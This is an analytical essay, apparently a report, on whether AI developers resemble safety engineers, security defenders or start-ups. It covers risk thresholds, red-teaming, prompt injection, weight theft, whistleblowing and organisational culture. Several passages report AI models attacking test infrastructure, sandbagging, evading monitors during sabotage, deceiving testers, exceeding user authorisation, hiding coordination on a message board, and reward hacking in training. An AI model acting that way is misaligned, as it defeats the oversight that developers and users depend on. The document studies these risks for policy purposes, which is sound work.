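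At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. The company's leaders can accept or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. In nuclear security, by contrast, the government sets the risk limit.

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. This makes some sense, because refusing to help an attacker achieves little if he can get the same help elsewhere. But it lets the least careful developer influence everyone's limit, whereas a manufacturer can't get an unsafe aircraft certified just because a competitor sells a worse one.

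Developers also interpret their own rules. In February 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of failing to apply safeguards that its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. The safeguards were meant to address misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model with High cyber abilities could also work independently for long periods. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) points out that the models in the Hugging Face incident reportedly worked independently for days.

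Both sides can cite the framework's wording. Its list of required safeguards does not make them conditional on long-range autonomy, but the description of the risk next to that list mentions such autonomy. If a regulator had written the rule, a court could have settled what it meant.

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company no longer expects to pause unless it has a significant lead over its competitors. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's approach to AI legislation, lists the change among his complaints, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The new policy also puts less emphasis on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's evaluations.

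The case for dropping the pledge is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. The argument against dropping it is that the pledge no longer applies when competition is close, which is when it mattered most. Anthropic can still choose to wait. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start training its next frontier model in January instead of November. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he said no incident had prompted the delay.

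Courts may eventually decide who pays when a developer's judgement is wrong. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that American courts can find a company negligent even if it followed standard practice in its industry. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care because the tug had no working radio receiver, though most tugs had none. A developer that left out a cheap safeguard might lose in the same way. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the damage from a catastrophe could be more than any company can pay. The public would then bear the rest of the loss without having accepted the risk.

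### What passing a red-team test means

Developers do much of their red-teaming themselves, increasingly with AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes attacker models that write jailbreaks. In one set of tests, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra couldn't have learned that attacker's methods. The tests also removed the extra filters that protect the public version, which gave attackers an advantage. An outside company, Gray Swan, also tested how well Astra resists prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of an AI agent that reads it.

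OpenAI scores these tests in two ways. One is an average, like an ordinary benchmark. In its own prompt injection tests, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, Astra's chance of resisting all of them would be:

100 attempts: 0.9979¹⁰⁰ ≈ 81 per cent

1,000 attempts: 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 12 per cent

Real jailbreak attempts aren't independent, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure and a clumsy one may keep repeating a trick that never works. For its most demanding jailbreak tests, OpenAI therefore reports a worst-case score, as a defender would, much as in a force-on-force exercise. The attackers read Astra's answers and change their approach. If they get 50 attempts, for example, Astra passes only if all 50 fail.

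When a model passes a security test, it means that particular attackers, with a given amount of time and access, found nothing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that it had found a "universal jailbreak", one that works on many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. But experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get past one model's biological safeguards as they had for a model released six months earlier. Effort is a useful measure for defenders, and testers similarly rate safes by how many minutes they resist a burglar with tools.

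Another way to judge a red team is to compare it with a different one, as Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes. Anthropic wanted an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined. In October 2026 it announced that it had met this goal, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties on its biological weapons filters between April and September. This comparison is more informative than a count of failed attacks, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

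The main criticism of AI red-teaming is that it has no common standard. The NRC, by contrast, has a written procedure for its exercises and publishes how many the guards lost. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes standards for how AI developers work with outside assessors as "nascent" and says developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the public sees. In September, OpenAI was still working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

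### When the model itself may be the adversary

Developers also test what a model does when nobody is trying to misuse it. This is closer to a safety test, except that the model may detect that it is being tested.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested whether models given the hardest ExploitGym tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that an absence of failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings, partly because models can be aware that they are being evaluated. An AI model may learn to spot tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test.

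OpenAI also found that Astra, when instructed, could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught and could sometimes get past internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. In other tests, it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. Even so, safety testers need some of a red team's suspicion to catch this kind of failure, because a model, unlike a pump, can deliberately underperform.

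A good result for one model may not apply to the next. The planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI cancelled its release in September, according to reporting quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The tests caught these problems, but the results also suggest that developers can't pool the records of successive models the way engineers pool those of similar pumps.

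### Safety cases for AI

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent". In guidelines on reinforcement learning dated 29 September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines covered only this kind of training, not the use of finished models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for research, internal use and public release.

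Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is organised much like a safety case, with numbered claims and supporting arguments. One claim is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is "very unlikely". The term means that a model has seriously harmful aims in most situations and nobody has noticed. Four arguments support the claim, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models and tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone supports only a conclusion of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

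Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose, as an invented example, that each would wrongly clear a dangerous model one time in five. If they were independent, all four would clear it once in 625 times. But if half of each argument's errors had a shared cause, the chance would be:

0.5 × 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.2)⁴ ≈ 0.1, or 1 in 10

As with the two cooling pumps, a single cause could make several checks fail together. One possible cause is that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, which its report lists as a limitation. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

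Writing the argument down makes such weak points easier to find, even if it contains no numbers. The larger difference from nuclear power is that no regulator has to accept the argument before the company proceeds.

### Outside audits and embedded evaluators

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to check developers' claims using confidential information. The audits would cover the whole company, including its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm before its release. They propose four levels of assurance, ranging from the first, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the fourth, where auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

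Current practice reaches the first level at best. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say the top two aren't yet feasible. They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, since an AI system can change within days. Nuclear inspectors rarely face this problem because a reactor is unlikely to be replaced so soon after an inspection.

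Embedded evaluators would be based inside the company. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to hosting them. Amodei's November proposal would give them employee-like access, make independent testing compulsory, and let regulators block both commercial releases and internal training. Under such a law, the evaluators would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors. Until then, the company decides whether to act on what they find.

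### The habit of shipping and fixing

Software start-ups often release an early version, see what goes wrong and fix it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) credited "iterative deployment", or gradual release, with improving its safety practices. Unlike an aircraft maker, a developer can learn from millions of users, who find problems that no laboratory would think of, and can often fix a fault for all of them at once.

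It also puts pressure on testing time. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. The framework OpenAI published that April emphasised automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. OpenAI revised Astra's system card on three dates in the month after launch, once to correct results from a misconfigured test.

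The start-up approach of releasing a product and fixing it later fails when the first fault does permanent damage. A developer can't recall a stolen model, or a weapon that someone has built with a model's help. One of OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. With Astra, OpenAI also partly reversed the start-up approach, because it began with stricter safeguards than it ultimately intends and planned to widen access to advanced cyber work in stages.

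### Which model do developers resemble?

The answer depends on which part of their work one looks at.

| Feature | What leading AI developers do | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the limit | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Defender |
| Decision on remaining risk | Company leaders decide, with board oversight | Start-up |
| Tests for misuse | Red teams, sometimes with worst-case scores | Defender |
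| Tests of the model's own behaviour | Average scores and staged temptations | Safety engineer, with a defender's suspicion |
| Argument for going ahead | Written claims and evidence, with risk in words | Safety engineer, at an early stage |
| Outside checks | Mostly by invitation, on negotiated terms | Start-up |
| After release | Monitoring, quick fixes and wider access over time | Start-up |

AI developers have taken most of their methods from safety engineers and defenders, but the authority to use them remains with the companies themselves. An airline can't overrule the FAA's decision to ground an aircraft, and a nuclear operator can't choose its own design basis threat. An AI developer can still rewrite its own risk threshold, and several of the changes since July 2026 depend on the companies' continued support.

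## What is the case for AI developers to adopt a security culture?

AI developers have three main reasons to adopt a security culture. People want to steal or misuse their models, training can find rare flaws much as an attacker would, and a first catastrophe might leave nobody able to learn from it. Few people dispute the danger from human attackers, but experts disagree about how much protection is enough. A security culture brings secrecy and suspicion, and can draw attention away from everyday harms.

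### Thieves, misusers and insiders

Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer can't take the weights back. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words, so a thief would avoid nearly all the expense.

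RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal an AI model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. Attackers had already used most of them against other targets. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

By early 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. In 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with researchers, and someone soon posted the weights online. In January 2024, the French company Mistral said a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Both leaks apparently began with someone who had legitimate access.

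More recent evidence concerns insiders and misuse. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model in attacks on about 30 organisations. The hackers had got past the model's safeguards partly by posing as security testers.

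Research ideas are harder to protect than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A researcher could give away such a method in a short conversation at a conference.

### How much protection is enough?

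RAND describes five security levels, each with a stronger attacker in mind.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop | Independent layers of protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their standard operations | 4 |
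| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | 8 |

RAND's security levels resemble the design basis threat used in nuclear security, except that RAND leaves each developer to choose its own level. Extra layers of security, like backup pumps in a reactor, help only if they don't share a weakness.

RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements meant to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Under the draft, the developer's most sensitive network has no outside connections. The computers that hold the model weights sit in a separate part of that network, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave.

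Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte per second. Copying them out would take:

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

Limiting how fast data can leave a developer's network slows the theft of model weights, which are large files, and gives the security team time to notice. A page describing a new training method would still get out in a fraction of a second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly hinder legitimate work.

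The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen. If each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year (an invented rate), the yearly chance of a leak would be about 10 per cent with 1,000 people and 0.3 per cent with 30. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or impractical. Software that lets researchers use the weights without copying them would allow more people to work with them at less risk.

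Opinions on the top levels ranged from the view that Security Level 3 (SL3) measures would stop anyone to the view that nothing would seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. If the second view is right, a developer could spend heavily on SL5 and still have its model weights stolen. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for a national effort to reach that level.

Protection is also worth less if an equally capable model will soon be public. A developer six months ahead of freely available models is protecting a six-month lead, though that may give defenders enough time to fix the flaws the model can find. The lower security levels are much easier to justify than the top ones, because they consist mainly of ordinary good practice. Developers can't postpone a decision on the top levels indefinitely, because secure buildings and specialised chips take years to plan.

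### How training can make a rare flaw common

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about the danger of superhuman AI. Yudkowsky has long argued that AI developers need the mindset of computer security even when nobody is attacking them. Conditions that expose a pump's weak points arise by chance, but training searches a huge number of possible behaviours for ones that score well, so it tends to find any strange behaviour that a scoring error rewards.

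Suppose a program that marks a model's answers has a bug, and one answer in a million exploits it to get full marks. An engineer who checks 10,000 answers at random has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing one. But if each round of training doubles how often the model gives such answers, after 19 rounds their share will be:

2¹⁹ ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 52 per cent

Cheating spread in a similar way during one of OpenAI's training runs. Developers should look for the worst behaviour that training could produce, and keep some tests out of training so that the model can't learn to satisfy them.

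The case for a security culture is stronger the more a trained model behaves like an adversary. A model that finds a grading error by accident needs less strict safeguards than one that plans ways to evade them.

The main objection is that a model has no intent to do harm, so its failures are a matter for safety engineers. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) also separates the two fields by intent and classes misaligned objectives as a safety problem. It compares them to two ways of protecting a message. A checksum, a short number calculated from the message, reveals accidental damage. An attacker can change the message and calculate a new checksum, so protecting against deliberate changes requires a secret key. Developers can also choose what a model learns from and retrain it, which no defender can do with an attacker.

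Yudkowsky's side can answer that a search can get past a check without intent. A test that the model never trains on works rather like the secret key. This answer is convincing for flaws in scoring, but much weaker as evidence that models will generally work against their developers.

Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models as insider threats. They expect many defences against state hackers to also hinder a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems, though their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for models. A developer that doubts Yudkowsky's argument would still get some protection against such a model by securing its weights against people.

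### Air traffic control as a standard of seriousness

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI companies with air traffic controllers in *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, published on their book's website. American aviation handles more than 44,000 flights a day and has averaged about one fatal accident a year over two decades. After one such accident, investigators found that an engine blade had broken from a fatigue crack after 32,636 flight cycles, and they compared it with other cracked blades. Yudkowsky and Soares see nothing comparable at AI companies, which they accuse of offering vague reassurances.

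They also compare the risks that NASA and AI developers accept. NASA requires the chance of killing the crew on a rocket launch to be no more than 1 in 270. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, which is at least 27 times higher. The two figures measure different things, because NASA's covers one mission and Amodei's covers AI development worldwide. But unlike NASA's crew, most people whom AI might harm have not volunteered for the risk.

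Air traffic control is an odd comparison to use in support of a security culture, because it is a safety institution. Yudkowsky and Soares admire its thorough investigations and attention to small surprises, which are safety habits. They are also too generous to the FAA, which runs air traffic control and failed to act on years of close encounters between aircraft near Washington. Their claim that no developer is "even mildly cautious" has become harder to defend since OpenAI published a detailed account of its July incident and paused some of its training.

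They think nobody, however careful, could safely build superhuman AI with current methods, so better habits wouldn't satisfy them. They use the comparison as part of their case for not building it.

### Can developers learn before a catastrophe?

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that humanity "only gets one real shot" at superhuman AI. This assumes that a failure could be too large to recover from, and that smaller failures beforehand wouldn't teach developers enough to prevent it. If both are true, learning from accidents, as airlines do, would come too late. Developers would have to find weaknesses in advance, as nuclear guards do when they train for an armed assault that most of them will never face.

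Some scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and they couldn't test this safely. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided he would leave if the probability was above 3 in a million. The scientists understood the physics well enough to calculate the answer before they tested a bomb. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a new model will do, so they have to rely more on red teams and on limiting what a model can access.

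The usual reply is that near misses and smaller failures do happen and developers learn from them. OpenAI, for example, tightened its rule for severe alerts after the Hugging Face intrusion. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe an "ever-growing array of warning signs", so part of their complaint is that companies ignore the lessons available to them.

However, lessons from weaker models may not apply to stronger ones. If a model can't get out of its test environment, engineers don't learn what it would do outside. Near misses give developers some practice before a catastrophe, but that practice may not prepare them for the most important failure.

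### Secrecy and the right to warn

Tighter security makes a developer's work harder for outsiders to check. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list measures for their higher security levels that include reviews of staff publications and social media posts, limits on foreign travel and "canary traps", in which each employee typically gets a slightly different version of a document so that a leaked copy shows who leaked it. The highest level includes on-site living quarters. An independent researcher testing a safety claim would struggle to get the information from people working under such rules.

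Secrecy can also silence employees. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce these terms. The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The letter had 13 signatories, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024).

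The signatories asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- refrain from punishing staff who disclose confidential information about risks publicly after other channels have failed.

The last request conflicts most directly with a security culture because a public warning may also help an attacker, as in the case of the air marshal Robert MacLean. The signatories tried to limit this danger by making public disclosure a last resort, which works only if the other channels work. An employee can report a weakness to a regulator, for example, without helping an attacker.

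California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers at AI companies since January 2026. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits it with recognising the need for a secure reporting channel and notices telling staff their rights. But the law mainly protects employees who assess or manage serious risks. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

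Suppose a network engineer notices that test agents are reaching the internet. SB 53's whistleblower protections may not cover him, because managing AI risk isn't his job. California's general whistleblower law protects him if he reports a breach of the law, but a dangerous test may be legal. It is also unclear which companies SB 53 covers. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) could identify only OpenAI and xAI as covered developers from public information.

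Secrecy and whistleblowing conflict less than they seem to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection among their security measures, starting at the second of their five levels. They intend it for security concerns, but a developer could also use it for worries about a model. Employees who trust that they can raise concerns internally have less reason to go to a journalist.

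### Suspicion among colleagues

Preventing insider threats requires watching everyone. RAND's SL4 includes occasional tests of employees' integrity, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add monitoring for unusual behaviour and rules about reporting personal relationships.

Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, three of whom are spies. Its monitoring software flags 90 per cent of spies and 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag about three spies and 30 innocent people, so about ten out of every eleven people flagged will be innocent. An employee who copies documents at night before contacting a regulator may look exactly like a thief. If managers treat every alert as an accusation, staff may also become reluctant to admit mistakes, the damage to trust that Jore feared.

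The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted largely agreed that strong security harms productivity and company culture, but disagreed about whether the benefits justify the harm in a particular organisation. A developer can reduce the harm by monitoring access to the most sensitive files instead of everything employees do at work, and by having someone other than the employee's manager review the alerts.

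### The UK institute's change of name

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would study everything from social harms such as bias to the most extreme risks. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced a new team to study criminal misuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes him as promising that the institute's work "won't change". The same announcement said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

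Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly excluded bias. He thought this could leave a range of harms unaddressed. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the move a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations" (both quoted in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

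Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, warned instead in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (Khlaaf, 2025) that officials might use security to justify superficial checks, and so approve AI for military use before it was ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships. The government had announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day it renamed the UK AI Safety Institute.

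In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) replied that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also wrote that the country could not ignore risks from the models themselves. The headline of Meyer (2025), *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, therefore overstated the change. The institute kept working on extreme risks, including accidental ones, but Birtwistle was right that it had given up part of its original remit.

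A developer could narrow its attention in the same way without announcing it. Lin and colleagues give the example of a medical AI system that is secure against data theft but unsafe because of built-in bias. A security team could approve such a system because nobody has attacked it and no data has leaked, even though it leads to worse treatment for some patients. If the security team also decides which problems count as serious, nobody may have the authority to delay the release.

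## What is the case for a safety culture, or for both at once?

The main argument for a safety culture is that harm from AI depends on how organisations build and use it, so a developer can't prevent it just by improving the model and keeping intruders out. Staff also need to be able to report problems without fear, and someone who isn't under pressure to release products needs the authority to stop dangerous work. The argument for adopting both cultures is that safety staff tend to overlook attackers, while security staff tend to overlook ordinary accidents.

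### Why a better model may not be enough

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Roel Dobbe (2022) applies to AI seven lessons that Nancy Leveson drew from accidents in software-controlled systems. The first is that reliable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system. Dobbe's example is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Engineers may remove the statistical bias from its predictions, but officers who already police some neighbourhoods too heavily will still make more arrests there. If the engineers train the next version on those arrests, the bias returns.

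Dobbe therefore wants designers to analyse everyone involved in a decision as well as the software. Whoever controls a process, whether a person or a machine, needs four things:

- a goal that includes safety limits
- the power to change what is happening
- feedback about what is happening
- an accurate idea of how the process works.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly because of software that rated families' risk. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. In Dobbe's analysis, the system used illegitimate information to influence decisions, had no safeguards and did not account for how a false accusation would affect a family. More accurate software would have led to fewer false accusations, but wrongly accused families would still have needed a way to appeal.

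The same four conditions help explain the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's managers had the power to stop the test, but they lacked feedback because they didn't know about the agents' message board.

Leveson also teaches that systems drift towards higher risk, especially when managers try to cut costs. Dobbe concludes that organisations need audits, investigations and reporting systems as long as an AI system is in use. He considers freedom from blame the most important lesson and recommends a just culture like aviation's. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Press coverage focused on the driver. The NTSB also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done little about their tendency to stop paying attention, which it attributed to the company's "inadequate safety culture".

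Dobbe's cases show that organisations contribute to harm from AI. They are weaker evidence that his remedies would have prevented that harm, because he analysed the cases after it had happened. He also warns that applying these methods to AI is not straightforward.

They are hardest to apply to a model that people can use for almost anything, since a designer can't set safety limits without knowing the use. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) calls safe general-purpose AI an "oxymoron". That goes too far as advice to developers, because they can at least set limits on their own training and tests. Dobbe's approach also assumes that the organisation keeps control of the model, so it still depends on good security to prevent theft.

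### How organisations get used to warning signs

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that rubber seals would fail in the cold. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. Earlier flights had returned with damaged seals, and each safe return had made the damage seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance", and it can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

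*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers are prone to the same process and identifies four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | In an earlier disaster | At AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | NASA had already postponed the *Challenger* launch several times | Companies compete with one another, and the United States competes with China |
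| False assurance from success | Each safe flight made the next easier to approve | Uneventful releases make stricter standards harder to argue for |
| Structural secrecy, in which the division of work keeps information from the people who need it | Operators at Three Mile Island dealt with small faults informally, without reporting them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
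| Weakening of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the FAA's certification work on the 737 MAX | Developers write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

The second mechanism rests on a statistical mistake. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight. If each launch had a 4 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been:

0.96²⁴ ≈ 38 per cent

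Two dozen successful flights were therefore poor evidence that the shuttle was safe. A similar record would be even weaker evidence that a new AI model is safe, because successive models differ more than successive shuttle flights did.

The evidence in the article is historical. Barkett and colleagues have no internal records from AI developers, and they chose three disasters because investigators had documented them well. Such cases can't show how often the four mechanisms lead to disaster. Suppose 10 of 1,000 organisations had a disaster, and the mechanisms were present beforehand in all 10 and in half of the other 990. Only 10 of the 505 organisations with the mechanisms, about 2 per cent, would have had a disaster. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalised deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But the review covered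 research that applied the concept, so it was likely to find examples.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They concede that AI developers are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing was, and that the changes in developers' policies could equally be signs of learning. They suggest that developers are probably learning if their policies change when new safety information appears, but probably normalising deviance if the policies loosen when a competitor moves ahead.

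Developers have both tightened and loosened their safety policies so far. OpenAI made its rule for severe alerts stricter after the Hugging Face incident, which looks like learning. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause looks less like learning, since the company now makes pausing depend on its lead over competitors. Two examples can't show whether developers' policy changes generally reflect learning, but researchers could test this by comparing the published versions of every developer's policy.

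### Why a company can't install a culture

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn companies against responding to drift by announcing a safety culture programme. AUC stands for "area under the curve", a common measure of how well a model sorts cases into categories, and the title echoes Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars. They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey's point that engineers often treat culture like an operating system they can install. Culture makes some actions acceptable, such as a junior pilot overruling a captain, but whether those actions change anything depends on who has power and what the organisation rewards.

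Silicon Valley Bank had a formal process for finding risks, and its risk staff ran a test that showed the bank would be in trouble if interest rates rose. According to Kroll and colleagues, the bank then changed the assumptions in its model. It collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen.

Appointing an official critic can fail in a similar way. In experiments on group decisions, a devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew that the dissent wasn't sincere. A critic at an AI developer would also need access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

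Kroll and colleagues are more hopeful about a practice that large internet companies already use to keep their services running. Suppose a company decides that its service should work 99.9 per cent of the time. In a 30-day month, this allows for:

30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 ≈ 43 minutes of failure

Once failures have used up the 43 minutes, engineers can delay new features that might cause more failures. Managers can overrule them, but must then explain the decision in a written review. The method works because managers accept the limit before they know which launch it will delay. An AI developer could similarly decide in advance how many unexplained severe alerts would stop a training run. However, an internet company loses money when its service fails, whereas much of the harm from an AI model may fall on people outside the company. Kroll and colleagues think regulation may have to provide the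 missing incentive.

Their evidence comes mostly from published studies of past disasters, along with some research on how teams and AI companies work. It supports their warning about empty rituals better than any particular remedy. They acknowledge that there is little research on whether documenting AI systems makes them safer, and that no one yet knows whether Leveson's methods will work for AI. They also reject concern about hypothetical future AI as a distraction from present harms. This is a weakness, because an organisation that waits for a danger to become real may be repeating the mistakes they describe.

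### Manheim's obstacles three years later

David Manheim, who studies risks from AI, gave several reasons in a 2023 preprint why the industry would struggle to build a safety culture. People pay attention to dangers they meet often or that could hurt them, but most of the AI risks he considered were rare, lay in the future or would fall on others. Safety cultures usually grow around routines such as checklists and drills, and AI developers had few of these. Their habits came from start-ups, which want to move fast, and from universities, which value openness and where few researchers worry about the effects of their work. People in AI also disagreed about what the risks were.

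The lack of routines has changed most. Leading developers now have red-team tests, capability thresholds and, at OpenAI, a 30-minute rule for severe alerts. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes similar routines for researchers, including required documentation, adversarial tests and several layers of safety checks. It adapts principles from organisations such as air traffic control centres, which stay "preoccupied with failure" even when things go well. Routines can become box-ticking, as Manheim warned, but they give staff something specific to practise.

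Harm is also less distant for AI developers than it was. The incidents of 2026 gave them real failures to study, took up their time, caused them legal trouble and reduced public trust in them. But most of the direct damage still fell on others, such as Hugging Face. An engineer who approves a dangerous test doesn't share the risk the way a pilot shares it with passengers.

Start-up habits have only partly weakened. OpenAI paused some training and cancelled a release in 2026, but it also released Astra two days after rating the model Critical for cybersecurity. Most leading developers have moved away from the academic habit of openness and keep their models' weights secret.

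AI developers' written commitments to a safety culture were still weak at the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the published policies of 12 developers. Eight, including Google DeepMind, scored 10 per cent or less for risk culture, while Anthropic scored 50 per cent. Some did much better on channels for raising concerns, including Microsoft at 75 per cent and Anthropic at 90 per cent. Anthropic scored well partly because it let staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns publicly. The ratings cover only what companies wrote, so a company with good habits and a short policy would score badly.

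Manheim thought audits would be most useful once a company cared about safety, though they might also expose companies that didn't. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the culture itself. They cite a safety-research scale that runs from "pathological" organisations, which blame people and deny problems, to "generative" ones, which look for hidden weaknesses before anything goes wrong. An auditor could check, for example, what happened after the last ten warnings from staff, which would be more informative than asking whether the company has a reporting policy.

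### How far do the comparisons with aviation and nuclear power hold?

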